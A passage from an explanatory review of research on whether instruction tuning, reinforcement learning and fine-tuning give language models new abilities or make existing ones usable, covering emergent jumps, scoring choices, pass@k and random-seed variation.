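Murthy and colleagues also tried to separate failures of knowledge from failures to follow the instruction. Suppose the right option is "copper", a wrong option is "iron" and the model has to answer in capitals. Answering "IRON" is a failure of knowledge, while answering "copper" is a failure to follow the instruction. A program that checked for common mistakes of each type could classify about 80% of the errors, some of which belonged to both types.

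The strongest models made fewer knowledge errors but still made many instruction errors. Separating the two kinds of error comes closer to measuring s and c separately than a failure rate does, because a single answer gives information about both. But it works only for simple changes to a short answer, and the unclassified fifth may well contain the worst failures.

### Following a wrong instruction

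In all these tests, a model gets a better result by following the instruction. But in ordinary work, an instruction can be wrong, and a model that follows it may then look less skilled than it is.

*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) tested this with five coding models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and GLM-5. The models tried to repair faulty programs after receiving a correct diagnosis, receiving a wrong one, or working out the problem themselves. They did best with the correct diagnosis, less well on their own, and worst with the wrong diagnosis.

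The researchers also asked the same models directly whether the wrong diagnosis identified the real cause of the fault, and the models overwhelmingly answered that it did not. Yet they still made more errors when given that diagnosis and asked to repair the program, though GPT-5.3 Codex was affected least. Someone who saw only the failed repairs could easily conclude that the models couldn't tell a good diagnosis from a bad one.

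## Comparing models before and after instruction tuning

Changing the instruction can show whether a model uses a skill when asked, but not where the skill came from. Researchers can investigate that by comparing a tuned model with the base model it started from, giving the base model solved examples to indicate what the user wants. If the tuned model solves tasks that the base model still can't, tuning may have added a skill. If both solve the same tasks, tuning probably just made existing skills easier to use.

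Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, made this comparison with 90 tuned models. They started from three base models: LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, LLaMA-2 with 13 billion and Mistral with 7 billion. For the main models they used 20,000 training examples from 37 of the FLAN datasets. They tuned the 13-billion-parameter model three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. They then ran 21 tests in five settings:

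- The base model gets a question and no examples.
- The base model gets the question after solved examples from the task's own training data.
- A model tuned in the same way as FLAN gets the question and no examples.
- A model called SampleGen, which the researchers tuned to write its own solved examples, writes two of them and then answers the question.
- The base model gets the question together with the examples that SampleGen wrote.

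The last setting separates recognizing a task from performing it. SampleGen's answer may not depend on its examples, so its own score doesn't show whether the examples were good. If they help the base model, SampleGen must have identified the type of task from the question.

These are some of the results for the 13-billion-parameter model, as percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Chance | Base, no examples | Base, solved examples | FLAN-style tuning | Base, SampleGen's examples |
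|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 25 | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| Social situations (SocialIQA) | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 | 54.1 |
| Story endings (StoryCloze) | 50 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 | 63.2 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 | 35.9 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 50 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 | 48.4 |
| Logical deduction | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 | 21.2 |
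| Tracking shuffled objects | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 | 15.2 |

The mathematics result is a clear case of a skill that the base model had but did not use. Guessing among the options would give 25%, so the base model's score of 0.7% means it almost never answered in a form the scorer accepted. With solved examples, it beat the tuned model. It also scored 52% with SampleGen's two examples, although the tuning data contained no GSM8K problems. Two examples can't teach a model arithmetic, though SampleGen might sometimes have written one so close to the question that the base model could copy the answer.

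To compare the models across all the tests, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation. This puts the tests in order of score for each model and measures how well the two orders agree:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of tests and d is the difference between a test's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Bigoulaeva and colleagues chose a correlation because comparing the scores directly would be unfair to the base model, which had seen only a few examples of each task.

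They found statistically significant correlations between tuned and base models for all three starting models. On tasks from outside the tuning clusters, the tuned models solved none that the base model could not solve with examples. They concluded that tuning extends the base model's abilities, depending on the tasks in the tuning data, but "does not lead to fundamentally novel capabilities". In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024), Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues likewise found that instruction tuning did not improve knowledge or skills. When they adjusted all of a model's weights, its knowledge got worse.

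### Pompous prompts and neutral labels

In one of three controls, Bigoulaeva and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the SocialIQA prompt in six increasingly convoluted versions. The original only labelled the question and the options, while the last version asked for "profound intellectual consideration and meticulous scrutiny" of a "conundrum". The researchers reasoned that if tuned models worked in a fundamentally different way from untuned ones, complicated prompts should affect the two differently.

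The researchers reported that the correlation held, but the two models responded differently. The first rewrite lowered the base model's score with examples from 63.7% to 52.3%, while the tuned model's score rose slightly, from 61.1% to 62.2%. By the sixth rewrite, the scores were 48.0% and 52.8%. We would expect this if tuning had made the model better at finding the request among the padding. The researchers also translated the prompt into Scottish Gaelic, but every setting then scored between 33% and 35%, about the same as guessing, so this test can't show whether the models differ.

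The next control replaced informative labels such as "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2". The researchers expected a tuned model that generalized better to outperform the base model here. They reported that both got worse, but the results in the appendix are more mixed. The base model with examples got worse on 12 of 19 tests, while SampleGen got worse on 11 and better on 8. On GSM8K, the base model fell from 57.9% to 45.8% and SampleGen rose from 49.4% to 55.0%. This control used a single run and did not include the FLAN-style model, so it is weak evidence either way.

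The remaining control varied how close the tuning data was to the test. The researchers tuned versions of the 13-billion-parameter model on different sets of tasks and tested them on QNLI and on MNLI, another inference dataset:

| Tuning data | QNLI (chance 50) | MNLI (chance 33) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model with solved examples) | 51.5 | 41.5 |
| Text-generation tasks only | 54.3 | 37.6 |
| All tasks except inference | 66.3 | 51.2 |
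| All except inference, plus MNLI | 68.0 | 64.8 |
| All except inference, plus QNLI | 74.4 | 56.5 |

Scores generally rose as the tuning data got closer to the test. The trend was not statistically significant, which the researchers attributed to the small number of tasks tested.

The third row does not fit the paper's conclusion well. The base model scored close to chance on QNLI even with solved examples, but a model tuned without any inference data scored 66.3%. By the paper's own test, QNLI looks like a task that only the tuned model could solve.

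The tuned model may still not have learned a new skill. As with FLAN, a few examples may be a poor way to explain the inference task to the base model. The tuning data also included reading comprehension, which is similar to deciding whether a sentence answers a question. To find out whether the base model already had the skill, someone would have to test it with more examples, or after briefly training it on the format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did for MMLU.

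### Some tests are hard for every model

A tuned model's scores could correlate with its base model's simply because some tests are easier than others. Two students who have never met will probably both do better in beginners' French than in quantum mechanics, so if they sit the same 21 exams, their results will correlate even though neither learned anything from the other.

The scores in the paper's appendix allow a rough check of this. Across the 21 tests, the tuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2's scores have a rank correlation of about 0.68 with those of its own base model when that model is given examples in the prompt. The correlation is about 0.65 with the Mistral base model, also given examples. A different company trained Mistral, so the tuned LLaMA-2's scores correlate almost as strongly with those of an unrelated base model as with those of its own.

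The two companies may have used similar pretraining data, which would fit Bigoulaeva and colleagues' view that pretraining sets the limits. But a shared order of difficulty among the tests could produce the same correlation. The correlation also can't be used to measure a general improvement. If tuning raised every score by ten points, the order of the tests would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect.

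Many of the scores on tasks from outside the tuning clusters are close to chance, which makes the models' agreement on those tasks weaker evidence. On causal judgement, where guessing gives 50%, the base model with examples scored 50.2% and the tuned model 46.5%. On a test about the motives of characters in strange stories, the base model scored 52.6% and the tuned model 50.2%, and the base model's score varied from 48.6% to 55.0% across the three runs. Neither model could track shuffled objects. These results suggest that tuning did not give a model of this size those abilities, but they don't show that two capable models have the same strengths.

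Mistral's results show how much scoring can matter. After FLAN-style tuning, the model scored 1.9% on GSM8K, while its base model scored 62.3% when given examples. In one case the tuned model gave the right option, 48, and then continued with pages of meaningless sums. On another test it printed every option with a tick or a cross beside it. SampleGen, tuned from the same base model, scored 53.3% on GSM8K, so the low score probably had little to do with mathematical ability.

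All these models date from 2023 and have at most 13 billion parameters. Bigoulaeva and colleagues nevertheless conclude that concerns about language models as an existential threat are overstated. Their experiments can't support a claim that broad, but they do provide decent evidence that, in models of this size, a small amount of ordinary instruction tuning mostly makes existing skills easier to use.

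### The in-context-learning account of emergence

Bigoulaeva and colleagues build on an earlier study by Lu and colleagues (2024), which argued that in-context learning could explain apparent emergent abilities. Berti and colleagues report that this study tested models from four families, GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon, on 22 tasks. Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did only marginally better than guessing, except on a test of Hindu knowledge, which relies on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves general performance but does not produce genuine reasoning.

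The ability to work out a task from examples, like the ability to follow instructions, can raise scores on many tests at once. If only models above a certain size have it, many abilities will seem to appear at that size when only one has. Instruction tuning may then let a large model use the same ability with a description of the task instead of examples.

This account reduces a long list of surprises to one, which is a gain, but it doesn't quite show that nothing emerged. Researchers still have to explain why in-context learning improves as models grow.

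Some of the best evidence for a link comes from an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), which Berti and colleagues describe. The researchers continued pretraining two versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, one on Basque text alone and the other on Basque mixed with 20% English. The two became equally good at predicting Basque text, but within 2,000 training steps the Basque-only version had lost nearly all its in-context learning, which the researchers measured with number and letter puzzles that had no written instructions. Its scores on multiple-choice tests in Basque never rose much. The version with some English kept over 94% of its in-context learning, and its test scores rose by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

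As the account predicts, the jump occurred only in the model that could still learn from examples. But the Basque-only training also changed the model's weights much more, so it may have damaged other abilities that the tests required.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues add that in-context learning itself extrapolates from pretraining data. They cite findings that models reason better about numbers common in that data, and that tuned models struggle with unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks, such as addition in base 9.

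Berti and colleagues object that later models have made Lu and colleagues' findings outdated. They cite Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 96.4% on GSM8K, and OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. Such scores do make a list of what models can't do out of date. They don't directly refute Lu and colleagues' explanation, because a high score doesn't show whether a skill came from pretraining or from what developers did afterwards. This uncertainty matters more for o3 because it is a reasoning model. Developers train such models, usually with reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before they answer.

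### Many attempts at the same problem

Evaluators can give a base model a fair chance by showing it solved examples or by letting it make many attempts. A base model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts will usually fail a test that allows only one, but it has about a 92% chance of getting at least one right answer in 256. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 60%, its score on a single attempt improves greatly, even though the base model could already reach the answer.

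Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this idea to compare models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and m are correct, they estimate it as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

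where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With four attempts, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

In one experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems and tested it on these and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
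|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training made the model much more reliable, but the share of problems it could solve at all fell slightly. Yue and colleagues found the same general pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters, and in programming and visual mathematics. On 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a base model solved 23 at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one problem that its starting model had not.

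They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models sample good solutions more often but does not give them new ways of reasoning. They suggest this is because the model learns only from its own attempts. An attempt that strays far from what the base model normally writes is usually nonsense and earns no reward.

Yue and colleagues deliberately gave the base models no solved examples and note that these models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses. Some of the early gain on a single attempt could therefore come from learning to state an answer in the required form, as Lyu found in other models.

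The base model also does not always lead after many attempts. On MATH500, an easier set of problems, models trained with each of the six algorithms the researchers tried scored between 96.4% and 97.4% at 256 attempts, slightly above the base model's 96.2%.

#### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger model, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and it stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts they allowed.

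They compare this to instruction tuning on long reasoning instead of short responses. So training on written answers doesn't prevent a model from gaining abilities. The content of the answers seems to matter a great deal, and FLAN's short labels contained very little reasoning for a model to learn from.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can get a mathematics problem right by luck. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes base models look better than they are. They counted an attempt as a success only if the answer and the reasoning were correct. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so another language model judged each one several times, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases themselves.

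One study compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. When only final answers counted, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew. When the reasoning also had to be sound, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they came out after the base model's pretraining data had been collected. The advantage was less clear on easier problems, and there was none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

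Yue and colleagues also checked for lucky answers, and their results suggest the opposite. They read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. But they used a smaller model and much easier problems, and could check only a handful of AIME problems this way. The judge in Wen and colleagues' study, with only 8 billion parameters, might also overrate neatly written solutions.

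Wen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why a reward for right answers should improve reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. Compared with that average, the expected reward is

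- (1 − p)(α − β) higher for attempts with sound reasoning
- p(α − β) lower for attempts with flawed reasoning

With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, sound attempts earn 0.64 more than average and flawed ones 0.16 less. The algorithm reinforces attempts that earn more than the average, so sound reasoning becomes more common even though nothing checks the reasoning directly.

The argument works only if some attempts are already sound. If every attempt at a problem fails, all score zero, none beats the average, and the model learns nothing from it. The theorem therefore supports the idea that reinforcement learning improves reasoning, but it fits equally well with Yue and colleagues' view that the sound reasoning was present before that training.

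#### Problems gained and lost

An overall score can also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell. When the researchers trained only on the hardest group of problems, the trained model solved more than the base model on difficult tests, even with 256 attempts per problem.

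This is a serious challenge to the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing. Still, a model can fail 256 times on a problem it is able to solve. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it will fail all 256 about 77% of the time, so chance alone will make some problems look newly solvable.

The dispute therefore depends partly on how many attempts should count. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts, but they regard 128 to 1,024 as realistic. Many more abilities will count as new if the limit is ten attempts than if it is a million.

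### Combining skills a model already has

A more promising test is to train a model on simple skills and see whether it learns to combine them. For instance, a model may be able to reverse a word and to remove its first letter, but fail to do one after the other. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose old skills into genuinely new ones.

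Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied how models learn to combine skills through reinforcement learning. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5, 7 and 2 can make 40 as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2). After training, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and use arrangements of steps they had not met in training, so they can't just have memorized whole solutions. They learned balanced arrangements like the one above before deeply nested ones, such as 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)), and still struggled with some nested arrangements.

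*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar effect on ordinary problems. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on chains of three problems after training on linked pairs, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems.

Other experiments found clear limits:

- In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but mostly failed when a problem required two skills together. On problems that needed a new strategy, their scores stayed near zero in most settings.
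- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model with chains of three to five problems only if earlier tuning had included chains of two. Without those, it made no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills.

*Select and Improve* acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning needs the base model to succeed at least occasionally, and the models in these studies may have differed in how often they did. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 review, describes a similar view as the current consensus. On this view, reinforcement learning mainly makes success more frequent on tasks the base model already succeeds at, but may produce new behaviour on tasks just beyond what the model can do.

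Greater reliability on steps a model can already do can also produce what most people would call a new ability. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and a base model gets each one right 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will complete the solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 98%, it will succeed in about 36% of attempts.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

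Bigoulaeva and colleagues also claim more broadly that extrapolation from pretraining data is "limited to extending existing patterns rather than enabling truly novel inference steps". A recent result in mathematics bears on this claim. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

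No earlier text contained a proof of the hypothesis, so Claude can't have found one in its pretraining data. If "extending existing patterns" means that a model can't help to reach important new results, the proof refutes the claim. The proof also makes the claim much less reassuring than Bigoulaeva and colleagues suggest. It matters less whether a system has only recombined familiar steps if doing so can settle a problem that mathematicians had worked on for more than 160 years.

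If the claim is only about single steps, the proof doesn't refute it. Every line of a Lean proof follows from earlier lines by accepted rules, so a determined sceptic could describe any proof, including one by a human, as a very long extension of existing patterns. It's hard to see what evidence could count against that version of the claim.

The proof also doesn't show whether tuning adds abilities to a base model. Claude had been through pretraining and a great deal of later training. Alpöge also says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he guided Claude's approach until near the end. To separate these contributions, researchers would have to give Claude's base model the same guidance and many attempts at the same steps.

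## Statistical studies of sudden jumps across model sizes

When scores plotted against model size stay flat and then jump, something changed between two of the models, but the graph doesn't show what.

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such jumps in their 2022 paper on emergent abilities. On the arithmetic test where GPT-3's scores jumped at 13 billion parameters, Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until they reached 68 billion. Scores for unscrambling words and for answering questions in Persian jumped at around the same scale. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size, and Google's PaLM beat guessing only at 540 billion parameters.

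The list also covers methods, which count as emergent if they have no effect or hurt performance until the model is large enough. It includes instruction tuning because in FLAN, tuning helped only the largest models. Prompting a model to reason step by step beat asking for a direct answer only at around 100 billion parameters. By contrast, training a model to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit sums already helped at 40 million parameters.

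Size alone can't explain these jumps. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did about as well as guessing, while a PaLM model less than half their size did better. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or differences in architecture may be why.

### What could cause a jump

At least six things could produce the same graph, and each predicts something different:

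- Larger models gain a new skill. The jump should remain when researchers use gentler tests and fairer scoring.
- Larger models start to take the prompt as intended, or to answer in a form that the scorer can read. The jump should shrink or move when researchers help the smaller models with the format.
- The scoring gives no credit for partial progress. The jump should disappear when researchers score the same answers with a measure that does.
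- The test has too few questions to register low scores, or the graph has too few models. Adding questions or models should fill in the missing part of the curve.
- Training succeeds in some runs and fails in others. Training the same model again should sometimes give a very different score.
- Opposite trends cancel out. Plotting easy and hard questions separately should reveal changes before the jump.

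*U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that as models grow, scores on easy questions rise, fall and then rise again, while scores on hard questions fall and then rise. In a made-up example, four models of increasing size score 40, 50, 40 and 70 on the easy half of a test and 30, 20, 30 and 40 on the hard half. Their overall scores are 35, 35, 35 and 55, which looks like no change followed by a sudden jump.

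Several causes can also act at once. A model family might start using the answer format at one size and get better at the subject at the next, and a strict scoring rule could make both changes look more sudden.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of score. Their argument starts from the finding that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, tends to fall smoothly as models grow. For illustration, they suppose that the loss per token follows a power law,

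L = (N/k)^(−a)

where N is the number of parameters and k and a are positive constants. The probability that the model gets one token right is then p = e^(−L), which also changes smoothly.

Now suppose that an answer has n tokens and earns a point only if all of them are right. If the tokens are independent, the probability of earning the point is p^n. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
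|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The first and last columns change by equal steps, while the middle column stays near zero for half the table and then rises sharply. A short test makes the jump look more sudden, because a model that gets 0.6% of questions right will score exactly zero on a 100-question test about 55% of the time and seem to have no ability.

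Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't independent, but the formula fits some real jumps quite well. Berti and colleagues cite accuracy on three-digit addition, which rose from 1% at 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If each answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of these figures, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. That is a steady improvement, given that the last model is more than thirteen times the size of the one before.

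Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps could come from the way performance is measured. They had GPT-3 and InstructGPT models of four sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Performance jumped as the models got larger when an answer counted only if all of it was right. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens you would have to change to get the right answer, and the improvement became gradual. When they kept the strict scoring but added more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

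"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined which measures produced the jumps that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench. More than 92% of the jumps appeared under two measures. One requires the output to match the right answer exactly, and the other gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option.

The second measure has a threshold, though it doesn't require a long answer. On a question with two options, a model that gives the right option a probability of 49% scores 0, and a model that gives it 51% scores 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. When the researchers switched to the Brier score for tasks on which LaMDA had shown jumps, the jumps disappeared.

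This explains how a gradual improvement can look sudden, but not what is improving. The chance of getting each token right could rise because the model is better at arithmetic or because it more often recognizes that the user wants an answer. A model that responds to a sum by writing another sum scores badly on both exact match and edit distance. So we can't determine whether instruction following caused a score to rise from whether the rise was smooth or sudden.

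### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Berti and colleagues object that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 when asked to add 4237 and 5487, it is only one token away from the correct answer, 9724, but wrong by 7,000. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues used a logarithmic scale for the graph with extra test questions, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look fairly gentle. On a few tasks, such as one about the periodic table, scores jumped even under measures that give partial credit.

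Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation in 2022. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss improved in small models while the usual scores stayed close to random. They still thought partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

The main experimental reply, described by Berti and colleagues, came from Du and colleagues (2024), who trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training on twelve tasks. On four of these, scores stayed near chance until the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then rose. The four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and Chinese. Models of different sizes generally scored about the same once they had reached the same loss, which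 suggests that performance depends on how much a model has learned, whether through size or longer training.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with the Brier score and with the probability the model gave to the right option, and the jumps remained.

This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every jump. It is weaker evidence for a new skill, because MMLU and C-Eval are multiple-choice exams. If a model has learned that water boils at 100 degrees but not how to connect that fact with the letter C, it will give C a low probability. When it learns how the letters work, the probability it gives to the correct letter can rise quickly on thousands of questions at once. A smoother score will show this rise even though the model has learned nothing new about the subjects tested.

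Some jumps seem to involve the content itself. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text. If the biographies made up less than a critical share of the data, the model memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, it began to learn them. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds also appeared in the loss. How much a model knows can therefore change abruptly with scale, so a jump is not necessarily only about format.

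### Fine-tuning moves the jump

If small models fail only because they can't use what they know, some extra training should make the jump appear earlier. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tested this with OpenLLaMA models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including versions saved partway through pretraining. They tested each version with a few solved examples in the prompt, then trained it further on the task (fine-tuning) and tested it again.

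Like Du and colleagues, they plotted scores against pretraining loss. They described each curve with a flat line that turns upward at one point:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score before the take-off, A is the slope after it, and E is the loss at which the take-off begins. A higher E means a weaker model can do the task.

Fine-tuning raised E on both GSM8K and MMLU, and more training data raised it further. The researchers fitted the shift with

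E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of training examples and k, α and C are constants. Because the formula uses the logarithm of D, each additional shift of the same size generally needs far more data than the one before.

They used this formula to forecast jumps. None of the 3-billion-parameter versions had clearly made the jump with only solved examples in the prompt, so the researchers fine-tuned those versions on different amounts of data and worked backwards to estimate when a model would make the jump without fine-tuning. They then checked the forecast against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, and it was close to the actual jump on all four tasks. On MMLU and GSM8K, the forecast worked using only models trained with about a quarter of the computation that the jump required. On the other two tasks, it needed models trained with about half of that computation.

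Fine-tuned scores contain information about the coming jump that is missing from the flat part of the original curve. This is important because Wei and colleagues had defined an emergent ability as one that nobody could have predicted from smaller models.

### Hidden skill or new learning

Snell and colleagues don't claim to know why fine-tuning moves the jump. Fine-tuning could bring out a skill the weaker models already had, or speed up a change that further pretraining would have produced.

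In an additional test on MMLU, they replaced ordinary fine-tuning with a method that makes only a very restricted change to each of the model's weight matrices. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, the most restricted version trains about 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. It moved the take-off about as far as full fine-tuning did. Such a small change has less room for new knowledge, so this result fits the idea that the models mostly learned how to use what they already had.

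Changing the prompt, however, hardly changed the point at which performance took off. Before that point, models did no better with five solved examples than with none. The researchers also tried prefix tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short string of artificial tokens to put before the prompt. This helped models that had already taken off but not the weaker ones. If the weaker models had lacked only a clear statement of the task, the five examples should have helped them.

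These results are compatible if answering with letters is itself a small skill. Five examples can show a model that it should write A, B, C or D, but they may not teach it to match each letter with the text beside it, while a small change to the weights might. In the earlier formula for a test score, a model that lacks this skill has a low c, and a better prompt does not raise it.

The effect of more data counts somewhat against the idea that the skill was fully present but hidden. In the experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples. Snell and colleagues used at least a few hundred examples and still found that adding more moved the take-off. On GSM8K, where the training examples are mathematics problems, some of that shift may well come from the models learning mathematics.

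The MMLU training data could also have taught the models some law or history along with the format. MMLU has no proper training set, so the researchers fine-tuned the models on its test questions and tested them on separate validation questions, which cover the same 57 subjects. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training on other multiple-choice tests, and they still found that the rise began in a much smaller model. Their result is therefore better evidence that the early part of the MMLU jump comes from format.

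Even after fine-tuning, the weakest models stayed on the flat part of the curve. The effect of fine-tuning depended on something that models gained only from further pretraining.

### Training the same model many times

A graph of scores against model size usually includes only one training run per size, because training a large model is expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times with different random seeds. The seed determines details unrelated to the task, such as the model's starting weights.

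In one experiment, researchers trained 200 models of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups. Some added the longer numbers well, while others trained in the same way mostly failed.

This can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one scores 0%, and that the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises evenly from 9% to 81%. But someone who trains one model of each size will probably get something like 0%, 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%. In the real experiment, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of successful runs rose more steadily.

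There was also a real threshold at three layers, where runs that solved the longer sums first appeared, quite suddenly. Single-layer models never solved them, however wide they were, although they were perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on. Three layers was smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded, so a graph with one run per size could easily put the threshold in the wrong place.

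#### A split between valid answers and no answers

The researchers then ran a version of the experiment with real language models and MMLU. They took Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and trained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. The copies differed only in their random seeds.

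When multiple-choice questions made up 5% of the data, most copies of the smaller model scored close to 0%. At 10%, the copies split into one group that stayed near 0% and another that scored 25% (the level expected from guessing) or more. When the questions made up more than 20% of the data, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. The larger model reliably reached that level when they made up 10%.

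Zhao and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores to a failure to handle the multiple-choice format. Splitting the models at 10% therefore largely separates those that give valid answers from those that don't. Someone who trained one model of each size could get 0% from the smaller and 30% from the larger and report an emergent ability to answer exam questions, even though much of the difference came from how well the models handled the format.

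The two groups also appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the split doesn't depend on all-or-nothing scoring. But the set-up makes format failures more likely than ordinary training does. The researchers erased the part of the model that produces its output, so every copy had to relearn how to answer, while most of the model's knowledge probably remained in the earlier layers.

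In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different rules. For "The dog that can swim will bark," the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front and gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Most models with six layers and a suitable mix of data learned the correct rule and scored 100% on new sentences that distinguished the two. Others learned the cruder rule and scored 0%. All of them wrote questions, so the split came from their grammar rather than their answer format.

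### Thousands of models on one leaderboard

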